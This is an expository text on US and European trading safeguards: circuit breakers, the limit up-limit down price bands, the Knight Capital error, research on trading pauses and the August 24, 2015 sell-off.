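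The single-stock circuit breaker seems to have done some good. Because the SEC extended it in stages, researchers could compare stocks that had it with stocks that did not yet. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) did this and found that the rule made extreme price moves rarer and smaller, but that prices also took in new information less efficiently. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) describes Brogaard and Roshak's explanation, which is that traders with good information hold back some of their trading before the price nears the trigger, since a pause would stop them from using what they know. Comparing stocks with and without the rule gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison of paused stocks, because it also captures the rule's effect on days when nothing pauses. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the largest stocks came under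 the rule first and differ from smaller ones in many ways.

Meanwhile, the exchanges held on to their own designs. In March 2011 the SEC approved Nasdaq's Volatility Guard, which would have suspended trading on Nasdaq alone for 60 seconds in any of 100 stocks after a sharp move. Nasdaq postponed it as the common plan advanced and never used it. The NYSE kept its slow mode until January 2015. By 2013, Moise and Flaherty note, the NYSE and its sister exchange NYSE MKT handled only 12% to 13% of trading volume, so slowing trading there did little to slow the market. The SEC told the exchanges that it expected them to drop their own mechanisms once the joint plan was in place.

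### Cancelled trades and placeholder quotes

The trade cancellations of May 6 angered Senator Jim Bunning as well as traders. At the May hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), he called them arbitrary and a bailout for sellers who had chosen to sell at whatever price was available.

On September 10, 2010, along with the first extension of the single-stock circuit breaker, the SEC (2010) approved new rules on clearly erroneous trades. The rules set clearer standards and gave the exchanges less discretion. A firm considering buying in a crash could now work out in advance which purchases would stand, so it had less reason to stay away. The change only partly met Bunning's objection. An exchange could still cancel a trade to rescue a careless seller at the expense of a buyer who had taken a risk, but it had less freedom to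 choose the cutoff afterward.

In November 2010 the SEC approved a ban on placeholder quotes, such as a bid of one cent for a $40 stock. Market makers required to quote all day must now keep their bid and ask within a set percentage of the best prices in the market. The ban ruled out the most absurd prices of May 6, but a market maker can comply by bidding for a small number of shares, which a large sale will soon use up.

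### A new market-wide circuit breaker

The market-wide circuit breaker took longer to change. The exchanges and FINRA filed their proposals in September 2011, and the SEC approved them on May 31, 2012, the same day as the limit up-limit down plan. The new triggers took effect on April 8, 2013, and first halted trading in March 2020. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2012), the approval order, gives the exchanges' reasons for each change:

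| | Rule of 1998 | Rule approved in 2012 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow (30 stocks) | S&P 500 | A broader measure of the market |
| Triggers | 10%, 20%, 30% | 7%, 13%, 20% | The old ones did not halt trading on May 6 |
| Calculation of triggers | Every quarter | Every day | Closer to current prices |
| Halt at the first trigger | 30 minutes or one hour | 15 minutes | Faster trading and communication |
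| Last time for a halt at the first trigger | Just before 2:30 p.m. | Just before 3:25 p.m. | Leaves time for a normal close at 4:00 |

A fall that reaches the second trigger before 3:25 also halts trading for 15 minutes. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

The daily calculation completed a correction that regulators had begun in 1998. The NYSE had still been setting the triggers in points for three months at a time, so they could drift from the intended percentages. The new rule calculates them from the previous day's close.

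The SEC counted 13 occasions since 1962 when the market fell far enough to reach the 7% trigger, or about one every four years. The new rule would probably also have halted trading on May 6, from around 2:45 p.m. until about 3:00, by which time most stocks had in fact recovered. Investors who sold at the lowest prices would have been better off. But on a day that began with a gain, the market could still drop 7% in ten minutes without a halt. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, suggested a trigger based on speed, like the one for single stocks. The exchanges did not adopt it.

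#### Objections left for the trial period

The 3:25 cutoff, after which the market could fall 19% without a halt, drew the most objections. CME, the hedge fund group MFA and the securities industry group SIFMA wanted a 13% fall after 3:25 to end the day's trading. The exchanges were more worried about disrupting the close. A halt that starts at 3:24 ends at 3:39, leaving 21 minutes to trade, and a later one could leave almost none. The early close in 1997 had shown that this was a real problem. The SEC kept the cutoff, pointing out that the old rule had also required a 20% fall to halt trading late in the day.

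SIFMA and CME warned that pauses in individual stocks could delay the market-wide halt or prevent it altogether. The halt was triggered by falls in the S&P 500, which is calculated from the latest prices of its stocks, and a paused stock has no new price. If dozens of large stocks were paused in a crash, the index would show a smaller fall than investors were facing. SIFMA proposed an additional trigger for when at least 25 of the 500 stocks, making up a tenth of the index by value, were paused or stuck at their lower price bands. The exchanges replied that nobody could sensibly set such a number before seeing how the price bands worked. That was a fair answer, but it meant starting both rules without knowing how they would affect each other.

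Futures were another gap, because the SEC's power over joint plans covers the stock and options exchanges but not CME. The stock exchanges consulted the futures markets while drafting the new triggers, and CME has its own rules for halting trading when the stock market halts. The Brady report had recommended that a single agency settle questions that span both markets, but Congress never appointed one.

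### Knight Capital and what price triggers miss

On August 1, 2012, two months after the SEC approved the new rules, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US stocks, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's order router broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never tested the function again. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the marker that had once switched the old function on. A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders with that marker reached the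 eighth server on August 1, the old function started up, and the counter no longer stopped it when an order was complete.

In 45 minutes the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

The single-stock circuit breaker was in force that morning, but it was a poor defence against Knight's error. The SEC found that Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks. The price moved more than 10% in only 37 of those, and a pause required a move that large within five minutes. The rule also did not apply until 9:45, by which time the error had been running for some time. Above all, a price trigger cannot detect that a firm is buying billions of dollars of stock by mistake if enough others are willing to sell. Even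 when a stock did pause, the router would have kept sending orders once trading resumed.

In November 2010, the SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to screen them before they reach the market. The brokers' controls must block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them.

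Knight had some controls of this kind, but not where it needed them:

- The router did not compare the orders it sent out with those it had taken in, a check that should have exposed the fault almost at once.
- The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders.
- The main risk screen depended on a person watching it. It did not show the limits, and it ran late when trading was heavy.
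- Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error. Nobody acted on them.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows why the rule is useful and how much weaker it is than a limit enforced by the venue. Each broker builds its own controls, and the SEC may learn that they don't work only after they fail. Knight stood to lose far more from an error than from any likely SEC fine, yet it still hadn't installed the missing checks.

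### The European Union

The European Union took a looser approach. Its main law on securities markets, MiFID II, requires each venue to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply on that venue or on a related market. It does not require other venues to stop at the same time, and the EU has no market-wide circuit breaker. Venues choose their own triggers and halt lengths, within guidelines issued in 2017 by ESMA, the EU markets regulator. In a study for ESMA, Guillaumie and colleagues found that only about half of the venues published their triggers and that a few had no such safeguards.

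They also measured the halts' effects, using price and order data for 10,000 instruments from April to December 2016, before MiFID II applied. They counted the same stock on two venues as two instruments. They found 8,896 halts, about 45 per trading day. After a halt, prices moved less than before it and spreads were wider, but the halts did not appear to stop prices from reflecting new information. The calmer prices are weak evidence that halts work because, as with CME's five-second pause, prices would probably have calmed somewhat anyway. The study also treated all halts alike, although their designs differed a great deal.

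When the main exchange for a stock halted, trading on the other venues dropped drastically and liquidity dried up, even though those venues could stay open. Investors were waiting for the price from the main exchange's auction. Guillaumie and colleagues call this effect a "hidden" circuit breaker. It contradicts theory from the 1990s, which predicted that trading would move to the other venues. If traders stop anyway, forcing other venues to pause may matter less than the American rules imply.

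The European results might be very different if the whole market were falling, because most of the halts affected a few stocks on ordinary days, when waiting a few minutes did investors little harm. A venue that stays open with few bids is also dangerous for investors who do not know the main exchange has stopped, as the stock market was on May 6 for those whose orders arrived after the market makers had left.

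## The limit up-limit down plan for single stocks

The limit up-limit down plan, which has governed US trading pauses since April 2013, acts earlier than the single-stock circuit breaker did. It blocks extreme trades and pauses trading only if the price does not recover within 15 seconds. The exchanges first applied the plan to large stocks in the middle of the day. By May 2014 they had extended it to nearly all stocks and funds for the whole regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m.

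### How the price bands follow the market

The LULD Plan's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, the document that the exchanges signed (LULD is short for limit up-limit down), requires the operators of the consolidated data feed to calculate a lower and an upper price band for every stock:

1. They take the average price of the trades in the past five minutes. This is a simple average, so a small trade counts as much as a large one.
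2. They compare the average with the reference price in use. If the two differ by at least 1%, the average becomes the new reference price. Each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds.
3. They subtract a fixed percentage from the reference price to get the lower band and add the same percentage to get the upper band.

With a reference price R and a percentage p, the bands are R × (1 − p) and R × (1 + p), rounded to the nearest cent. If nobody trades for five minutes, the reference price does not change. The first reference price of the day is normally the opening auction price.

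The percentage depends on the stock's price at the previous close and on its tier. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, along with funds that trade more than $2 million a day on average. Tier 2 contains almost everything else. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the exchanges' committee that runs the plan, gives the current percentages:

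| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the plan doubles these percentages for all Tier 1 securities and for Tier 2 securities priced at $3 or less. Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily return of an index or a stock, always belong to Tier 2, and the plan multiplies their percentage by the fund's leverage ratio. A fund that aims for three times the daily return of an index has bands of 30%.

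The reference price follows recent trades, so the bands limit the speed of a price move but not its total size. Suppose a Tier 1 stock falls by 1.5% every minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average lags the latest price by about two and a half minutes, or a little under 4%. The 1% step can add almost another percentage point to the gap, but the price stays just inside a 5% band. At that rate the stock would lose more than a third of its value in half an hour without a pause. A fall of 3% a minute would soon reach the band.

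Many exchanges abroad instead set price limits for the whole day, usually as a percentage of the previous close. Moise and Flaherty list Taiwan, Tokyo and Kuala Lumpur among the markets that have set such limits. Under these rules, a stock may need several days to reach its new price after very bad news. The American plan lets a stock reach any price the same day, though trading may be interrupted along the way.

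### A gap in orders and a piece of news

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has traded steadily at $100, so its bands are $95 and $105. An investor sends an exchange an order to sell 20,000 shares at whatever price is available. The bids from $99.98 down to $95 add up to 12,000 shares, and the next bid is at $90. The exchange sells 12,000 shares and then has to stop, because $90 is below the lower band. The other 8,000 shares remain on offer at $95. The data feed still shows the $90 bid but marks it as unavailable for trading.

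The best ask now equals the lower band, so the stock enters a limit state. Trading continues, but only at $95. The feed freezes the reference price, and the stock has 15 seconds to leave the limit state. It leaves if buyers take all the shares offered at $95 or the seller cancels the order. Since nothing has happened to the company, a market maker who values the stock at about $100 buys the 8,000 shares two seconds later, and new bids appear at $99.90. The feed's operator then calculates a new five-minute average. If that average is $99.40, the new bands are $94.43 and $104.37.

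The seller got $95 for the last shares, and everyone else could keep trading. Under the single-stock circuit breaker, a sale at $90 would have paused the stock for five minutes.

Now suppose the same company announces at 11:00 a.m. that its main drug has failed, and investors decide the stock is worth about $80. The fastest sellers sell to the existing bidders above $95, and later sellers offer shares at $95. Nobody buys from them, because everyone expects to pay less soon. The highest new bid is $80. After 15 seconds, the primary listing exchange declares a five-minute trading pause.

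The reopening auction takes place shortly after 11:05. The bands do not apply to the auction, so it can match orders at $80 in one step. That price becomes the new reference price, with bands at $76 and $84. A shareholder willing to sell at $85 in the first minute could not do so, while traders whose old bids were above $95 bought shares that soon lost about a fifth of their value.

The 15 seconds are a rough test of why the price moved. A purchase at the band suggests that the book was only briefly short of orders, while a lack of buyers suggests news. But buyers may also stay away because they distrust their data, as many market makers did on May 6, 2010. The 15 seconds would then run out even though nothing about the company had changed, and the five-minute pause would give traders time to check their data.

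If a pause is still in effect in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the listing exchange goes straight to its closing auction. Since November 2017, under a reform that followed the events of August 24, 2015, other venues have had to wait for the listing exchange's auction before they resume trading.

### Straddle states

A stock can also enter a straddle state, in which one side of the market is blocked without a limit state or a pause. The summary on the LULD Plan's website uses a stock with price bands of $9.50 and $10.50. If the best bid is $9.40 and the best ask is $9.80, nobody may sell to the bidder at $9.40, because that price is below the lower band. But the ask has not fallen to $9.50, so there is no limit state and the 15-second clock does not start. Buyers can still pay $9.80, but anyone who wants to sell immediately has no bid they can sell to.

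A straddle state has no maximum length. It ends when someone bids inside the bands, when a seller lowers the ask to the band and so starts a limit state, or when new trades move the reference price. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal, but Moise and Flaherty found no such pause in their data.

They counted more than 2 million straddle states in Tier 2 securities in less than four months of 2014. About 98% lasted under five seconds, but more than 4,000 lasted between five and 30 minutes, and more than 4,000 others lasted longer. A later analysis by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, which the SEC (2019) cited when it made the plan permanent, found more than 140 a day that lasted over five minutes. They were most common in small, volatile and little-traded securities, and on days when a stock had no trade at the opening.

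The LULD Operating Committee considers straddle states much less important than pauses. It describes them as a sign of wide quotes when nobody is trying to trade, mostly at the start of the day. Of the 1,038,459 straddle states in 2025, a third occurred in the first 15 minutes, a rate per minute about 13 times as high as in the middle of the day. But the middle of the day is much longer, and 59% occurred then. In the last quarter of 2025, the average Tier 2 stock spent 2.27% of the first 15 minutes, or about 20 seconds, in a straddle state. That is a small nuisance for most investors, but an average over thousands of stocks is little guide to the effect on someone trying to sell one of the few that are stuck for half an hour.

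### What the early studies counted

The SEC approved the plan for a trial period and required the exchanges to study it. The exchanges submitted their main assessment in May 2015. According to the SEC's later summary, they found that the bands prevented trades at the kind of prices seen in the flash crash, and that cancelled trades were less common than under the single-stock circuit breaker.

Moise and Flaherty, writing in March 2017, were less favourable. They compared four months under the old rule with two later periods, one in which only Tier 1 securities had bands and one in which all securities did. Trading pauses became rarer in large stocks and far more common in small ones:

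| Period | Pauses per day, Tier 1 | Pauses per day, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breaker (December 2012 to April 2013) | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Bands for Tier 1 only (June to August 2013) | 0.16 | Old rule still applied |
| Bands for all securities (May to August 2014) | 0.21 | 29.19 |

Both studies found that more than 90% of limit states ended within five seconds, as the plan's designers had hoped. Tier 1 securities had only 181 limit states in the second period, about 16 of which lasted the full 15 seconds and ended in a pause. Tier 2 securities had hundreds of thousands, of which 0.2% lasted that long.

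Moise and Flaherty reached the opposite conclusion from the exchanges about cancelled trades, partly because they counted different things. The exchanges counted events, meaning days on which a single stock had at least six cancelled trades. Moise and Flaherty counted every cancelled trade. If an exchange cancels 500 trades in one stock after a computer error, the exchanges' method records one event, while Moise and Flaherty's records 500 trades. Counting events is better for measuring how often something goes wrong, and counting trades is better for measuring how many trades are affected. Neither method isolates the trades that exchanges cancelled because the price was clearly erroneous, since the public data do not give the reason for a cancellation.

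Moise and Flaherty found that cancellations fell in the first period and rose above their earlier level in the second. The fall is weak evidence that the bands reduced cancellations, because it also appeared in Tier 2 securities, which did not have bands yet. The exchanges' rules make the rise less surprising. For Tier 1 stocks above $50 and Tier 2 stocks above $25, exchanges could cancel trades at prices inside the bands, so these stocks could have erroneous trades without reaching a limit state.

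#### Faulty reference prices at the opening

Tier 2 pauses increased for a more basic reason. Many small stocks have no trade at the opening. Until 2016, the feed's operators set the first reference price for these stocks at the midpoint of the listing exchange's bid and ask, which can be far apart early in the morning.

Suppose a small stock closed at $20 the day before, and its first quotes were a bid of $10 and an ask of $50. The price bands were set around the midpoint, $30. At the time, the 10% bands for Tier 2 stocks were doubled to 20% for the first 15 minutes, so they stood at $24 and $36. The first seller who wanted about $20 could offer the shares no lower than $24. That offer equalled the lower band and started a limit state. Nobody would pay $24 for a $20 stock, so trading paused 15 seconds later, although the stock had not moved.

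According to an order in the Federal Register (2016), the exchanges studied these cases and found that most trading pauses would not have happened if the feed had started from the previous day's closing price. The SEC approved that change, known as Amendment 10, in April 2016. With this change, the bands in the example would have been $16 and $24, and the seller could have offered the shares at $20.

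The SEC economist Paul Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that trading pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the amendment. The drop was largest in Tier 2 and in the first half hour of trading, where a faulty first reference price would do the most harm, so the amendment very likely caused it.

This also explains much of the difference between the two early studies. The exchanges pooled all securities and removed the faulty opening prices from their analysis of limit states and pauses, while the SEC's economists, Moise and Flaherty, separated the tiers and kept the faulty cases. The exchanges therefore came closer to measuring how the bands would work with a sensible starting price, and Moise and Flaherty measured the problems that investors in small stocks faced in 2014.

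But faulty prices cannot account for the whole increase. Cutting 29 pauses a day by 75% would still leave about seven, many times the number under the old rule. Moise and Flaherty pointed out that Tier 2 securities also had more limit states and pauses later in the day. They added that the bands were tighter than the old triggers for these securities and covered the opening minutes, when the old rule had not applied.

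A second paper by SEC staff, from December 2017, examined volatility by looking for large price moves that quickly reversed. It found that the plan had reduced these moves compared with the single-stock circuit breaker, but only with some of the methods it used. When the SEC made the plan permanent, it mentioned once that the result depended on the method, and later cited the result without saying so.

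All of these comparisons are between different periods, and calm markets have fewer pauses under any rules. The plan's record for large stocks is still fairly good, with fewer pauses and limit states that usually resolved in seconds. For small stocks, the plan at first caused a great many needless interruptions, and the main fault took three years to correct.

### Whether a pause calms a stock

To begin to assess whether pauses help, which a count of them cannot show, Moise and Flaherty compared the last price before a pause with the price one minute after trading resumed. They reasoned that the price would keep moving in the same direction if news had caused the pause, and would reverse if the cause was a shortage of orders.

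In the 2014 period, almost no pause looked like a response to news. In Tier 1, the price returned to its earlier range in 87% of pauses, and the rest followed periods of very little trading. In Tier 2, the price returned to its earlier range in 46% of pauses, 53% followed periods of very little trading, and in about 1% the price kept moving in the same direction. Limit states are meant to deal with gaps in orders, and pauses with news, so these results suggest that the 15-second limit state was often too short for buyers to arrive.

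However, the test is biased toward that result because it counted any price within 5% of the last trade (10% in Tier 2) as a return to the earlier range. A $100 stock that fell to its $95 band on bad news and reopened at $92 would have been classified as a gap in orders, even though it had lost 8%. The Tier 1 figure is also based on only about 16 pauses.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019) made a stricter comparison in *How effective are trading pauses?*, using records of every order on Nasdaq. They matched pauses under the new rules with similar price moves from before the rules, when trading had continued. The difference is an estimate of the pause's effect.

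Hautsch and Horvath concluded that pauses protect investors but do not calm the market. Orders submitted during a pause helped the market find a new price, but afterward prices were more volatile and spreads wider than after comparable moves without a pause. Traders also behaved differently before a pause because they knew one might be coming.

Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found nearly the reverse on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where volatility fell and spreads narrowed after pauses. They used the fact that Tokyo's rules set the trigger in yen. A move of 100 yen is 10% for a stock at 1,000 yen and about 7% for one at 1,400 yen, so two similar stocks can differ in how close they are to a pause only because of their price levels. Comparing such stocks is closer to a random experiment than matching stocks from different years.

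The Tokyo order records also suggest how a pause can help. While trading was stopped, market makers and other firms entered orders against the direction of the move, at prices good enough to pull the next matching price back. The benefit was greatest in stocks that seldom trade and small in very volatile stocks that had already been falling, especially when the whole market was going down, which is when regulators most want pauses to work.

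The two results can both be right. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market with pauses to one without, so their estimate includes how traders respond to the rule's existence. Kasahara and Yamada compared stocks within a market that already had pauses, so their estimate leaves out effects that the rule has on all stocks. The exchanges also differ in their rules and in who trades on them. The Nasdaq comparison is more relevant to deciding whether to introduce pauses at all, but it assumes that price moves before and after 2010 were otherwise alike.

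Older studies reviewed by Moise and Flaherty suggest that the length of a halt matters. William Christie and colleagues compared two kinds of halt on Nasdaq in 1997 and 1998. Stocks that reopened after five minutes were more volatile and more expensive to trade afterward than stocks that reopened the next morning after a 90-minute period for quotes. An overnight halt gives investors time to read the news, but it also prevents shareholders from selling, and nobody has seriously proposed one for every sharp move in a stock.

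### Choosing the width of the bands

Narrower bands prevent more bad trades but also stop more trading that responds to real news. The SEC faced this tradeoff in 2019, when the exchanges asked it to make the plan permanent and to narrow the bands at the start and end of the day.

Until then the plan had doubled all the percentages from 9:30 to 9:45 a.m., because prices move most at the opening. This caused problems at 9:45, when the bands suddenly narrowed. Moise and Flaherty illustrate this with a simulated Tier 1 stock whose reference price has risen to about $106. Just before 9:45 its bands are about $95.40 and $116.60, and a moment later they are $100.70 and $111.30. A bid at $98 that was valid at 9:44 is now outside the bands, although neither the bid nor the stock's price has changed. In their data for 2014, 36% of all Tier 2 pauses fell in the five minutes after 9:45, which make up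 little more than 1% of the trading day.

Ending the double width would remove that sudden change. The exchanges argued that it would also prevent erroneous trades, which were especially common in the first 15 minutes. But when they tested the narrower bands on past trading data, they found that limit states and pauses at the opening could quadruple in ordinary stocks and triple in ETPs.

The exchanges based their forecast on firms' existing quotes, but predicted that traders would adapt, because a market maker who knows that the band is 5% away has a reason to keep its quotes inside it. Nobody could test this prediction in advance. The SEC approved the change in April 2019 as a reasonable balance between the two aims, noted that no commenter had opposed it, and asked the exchanges to report later on whether traders had changed their quotes.

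The same order ended the doubling of price bands at the close for Tier 2 securities priced above $3. With the doubled bands of 20%, a stock with a reference price of $100 could trade between $80 and $120 in the last minutes of the day. The forecast was that pauses in these securities would triple, but from a very low number.

In support of a later proposal, the exchanges said that traders did adjust. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) repeats this without giving any figures. The counts for the opening are consistent with it. In the summer of 2014, when the bands were twice as wide, Tier 2 securities had about seven pauses a day in the first 15 minutes. In 2025 the average for all securities was 7.3. But faulty opening prices had inflated the 2014 number, so the similar totals could hide a substantial increase after 2019. Either the feared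 fourfold jump did not happen, or it happened after Amendment 10 had already cut the number of pauses to a fraction of its earlier level.

#### A proposal the SEC refused

In October 2023 the exchanges proposed moving nearly all ETPs into Tier 1, which would have halved the bands for about 2,000 funds. Large fund companies and trading firms supported this, arguing that a fund holding many stocks is usually steadier than a single stock and does not need a wider band. Several individual investors objected that narrower bands would interfere with a free market or let exchanges control prices.

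The SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024 because it found the exchanges' evidence too weak. Its objections show how easily a study can make narrow bands look better than they are.

The exchanges had looked at trades that the narrower bands would have blocked and asked whether the price came back within five or ten minutes. If it did, the investor had presumably traded at a bad price and would have gained from the block. To measure this, the exchanges compared the trade price with the later midpoint between bid and ask. The SEC showed the flaw in this method with the example of a fund whose bid is $9 and whose ask is $11. If someone sells at $9 and the quotes stay the same, the midpoint is still $10, so the method records a $1 recovery that did not happen. When the exchanges repeated the work by comparing the midpoint with a later midpoint, one measure of how often prices came back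 fell from 74% to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The exchanges had also measured volatility by the change in the midpoint from one second to the next. A trading day has 23,400 seconds, and the SEC estimated that the typical unleveraged Tier 2 fund gets about 2,900 quote updates a day. The price therefore appears not to move in most seconds, which makes the fund look less volatile than it is.

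The broadest objection was that averages for Tier 2 ETPs mostly reflected twenty funds, most of them probably leveraged, which accounted for 80% of the shares traded in the group. The SEC feared that narrower bands would cause needless pauses in many of the other funds, since a fund that trades once an hour can move several percent between trades on an hour's news.

The exchanges have another reason to want narrow bands. They have discussed giving up their power to cancel clearly erroneous trades while the plan is in effect, and SIFMA has asked that every trade inside the bands stand. Buyers in a falling market would then know which of their purchases are final, but the bands would have to be narrow enough that no trade inside them is an obvious mistake.

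### How often stocks pause now

Trading paused 10,763 times in 2025, according to the LULD Operating Committee, or about 43 times on an average day:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22% |
| Pauses per 100 limit states | 11.7 | 11.1 | |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +18% |

Almost all of the pauses were in the stocks of small companies. About 65% were in Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of all securities. The roughly 1,000 large stocks in Tier 1 together had fewer than one pause every two days, while the roughly 270 stocks priced below $0.75 had around seven a day. A stock priced that low was more than 50 times as likely to pause on a given day as a Tier 1 stock, even though its price bands are far wider in percentage terms.

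Limit states have become much rarer since 2014, but pauses have not. There were about 12,000 limit states a day in the summer of 2014, nearly all of which lasted only an instant, and 389 a day in 2025. Correcting the opening prices probably removed many of the pointless ones, since a faulty reference price can push a stock in and out of a limit state all morning. There are now 43 pauses a day, more than the 29 that troubled the SEC's economists. Narrower bands at the opening and the growing number of listed funds may have contributed, but most pauses are in small stocks, which may simply have become more volatile.

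The committee concluded that the bands need no recalibration. Its report supports this with counts of events by tier, price and time of day. These counts would reveal a fault like the one at market openings in 2014, but they do not show whether the 10,763 pauses led to better prices for investors. The committee did not make a comparison like Hautsch and Horvath's.

### Dependence on one data feed

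Venues apply the bands they receive through the consolidated data feed, so a mistake in the feed reaches all of them at once. Nasdaq calculates the bands for the stocks it lists, and SIAC, which belongs to the NYSE's owner, calculates them for stocks listed elsewhere.

On the morning of June 3, 2024, SIAC's feed distributed faulty price bands, and trading paused in about 40 NYSE-listed stocks, including Barrick Gold and Berkshire Hathaway's A shares. The Berkshire shares had closed at about $627,000 the previous Friday but now showed a last price of $185.10, a fall of more than 99.9%, with no news to explain it. The feed's managers suspected a new software release and switched to a backup data centre that was still running the older version. The NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades at the abnormally low prices.

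Some investors lost money because of the pause itself. Customers of the broker Interactive Brokers saw the price of $185 while trading was stopped and placed orders to buy at whatever price was available. When trading resumed, there were very few sellers, and the orders were filled at prices up to about $742,000 a share. The NYSE declined to cancel these purchases, and the broker lost about $48 million when it took over most of them from its customers. Orders without a price limit are dangerous after any pause, especially when the last displayed price is wrong.

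The plan has a partial safeguard. Under an amendment described in the Federal Register (2017), a venue may calculate its own bands, which the exchanges call synthetic price bands, if it has a reference price but the feed has sent no bands. This does not help when the feed sends wrong bands, because the venue must still apply them.

A fault in the common bands leaves brokers nowhere else to send their orders, whereas a fault in the NYSE's old slow mode would have disturbed only that exchange. Each venue could check incoming bands against recent trades and reject any that were far from those prices, which might have caught the error in Berkshire's shares. But unless all venues used the same check, some would reject a band that others accepted, and the stock would again stop trading on one exchange while it traded on others.

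## August 24, 2015: 1,278 pauses in one day

On August 24, 2015, the whole market fell steeply for the first time since the limit up-limit down plan took effect, and trading paused 1,278 times. The plan mostly worked as the exchanges had written it. Most of the pauses were in funds that held shares of large US companies, and trading in many of them paused again within seconds of reopening. The morning revealed a weakness in the reopening auctions that the exchanges did not fully correct until November 2017.

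### The first fifteen minutes

Stock markets abroad had fallen by 3% to 5% before New York opened that Monday. SEC staff described what followed in a research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the note's summary. The E-Mini fell to 5% below Friday's close, the lowest price CME allowed before the stock market opened, and CME paused it from 9:25 to 9:30. The pause left traders without their main guide to opening prices for the last five minutes before the open.

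Nasdaq and NYSE Arca opened their stocks electronically at 9:30. On the NYSE, each stock has a dealer, called a designated market maker, who may open it manually on a volatile day after looking for a price that balances buy and sell orders. The NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. Stocks that had not yet opened there were already trading on other exchanges. To speed up the opening, the NYSE had excused the dealers from publishing likely opening prices in advance. The fund manager BlackRock argued in a paper that this left traders with less information about the stocks that opened late.

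SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. Within the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 and more than two fifths of those in the Nasdaq-100 traded at least 10% below Friday's close. Of the 41 largest companies, 21 (51%) fell by 10% or more during the day, compared with 30% of the smaller companies.

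Six of those 41 companies fell more than 20%, but only one of the six paused. The bands were initially set around each stock's opening price and were still twice their usual width for the first 15 minutes. A large stock that had closed at $100 could open at $88 and drop to about $79 without reaching its lower band.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading either, although by most measures the S&P 500 had fallen past the 7% trigger:

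| Measure of the S&P 500 on August 24 | Largest fall from Friday's close |
|---|---|
| The index as published | 5.2% |
| E-Mini | 7% |
| SPY | 7.8% |
| SPY's holdings, at the latest trade price on any venue | 8% |

The index company used prices from each stock's listing exchange, so the index included NYSE stocks at Friday's closing price until the NYSE opened them. SIFMA and CME had warned in 2012 that paused stocks could keep the index from showing a crash, and stocks that had not yet opened had the same effect.

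It is doubtful that a market-wide halt would have helped. According to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock proposes shutting stock market down when volatility spikes*, Stephen Luparello, then the SEC's director of trading and markets, thought it was good that none had occurred, because he did not think traders had needed a pause to gain confidence in their data. BlackRock wanted a new trigger that would halt the whole market once a certain number of stocks had stopped trading, according to BenefitsPRO's *BlackRock calls for halting stock market* (2015). A halt at 9:35 would have given the NYSE 15 minutes to open its remaining stocks, but it would also have delayed a recovery that was about to begin.

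### How funds came apart from their holdings

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its stocks because traders can profit from a gap between the two. Suppose the stocks are worth $100 per fund share and the fund trades at $98. A trader buys the fund and sells the stocks short, which means borrowing and selling them. The trader later exchanges the fund shares for the stocks, returns those to the lender and keeps about $2 a share. Purchases like this push the fund's price back up.

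At 9:35 on August 24, the same trader might have seen the fund at $85 without knowing what its holdings were worth, because many of them had not opened. Hedging was also difficult because SEC rules restrict short selling in a stock that has fallen 10%, and these restrictions took effect in more than 2,000 securities that day. A trader who bought at $85 might have had to hold the fund, unhedged, through a pause or a market-wide halt.

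The NYSE hired the consulting firm McKinsey to ask market makers why they had withdrawn, and Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) reported the answers to the exchange in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. Besides the problems of pricing and hedging, the market makers mentioned the limits on futures and the fear that exchanges would cancel their trades, although the exchanges cancelled very few. Some of their trading systems apparently treated the extreme prices as data errors and shut down. The risk limits that the market access rule requires also blocked some firms' orders until a person overrode them. According to BlackRock, market makers had to restart their automated pricing by hand after each pause, and many did not have enough staff for so many pauses.

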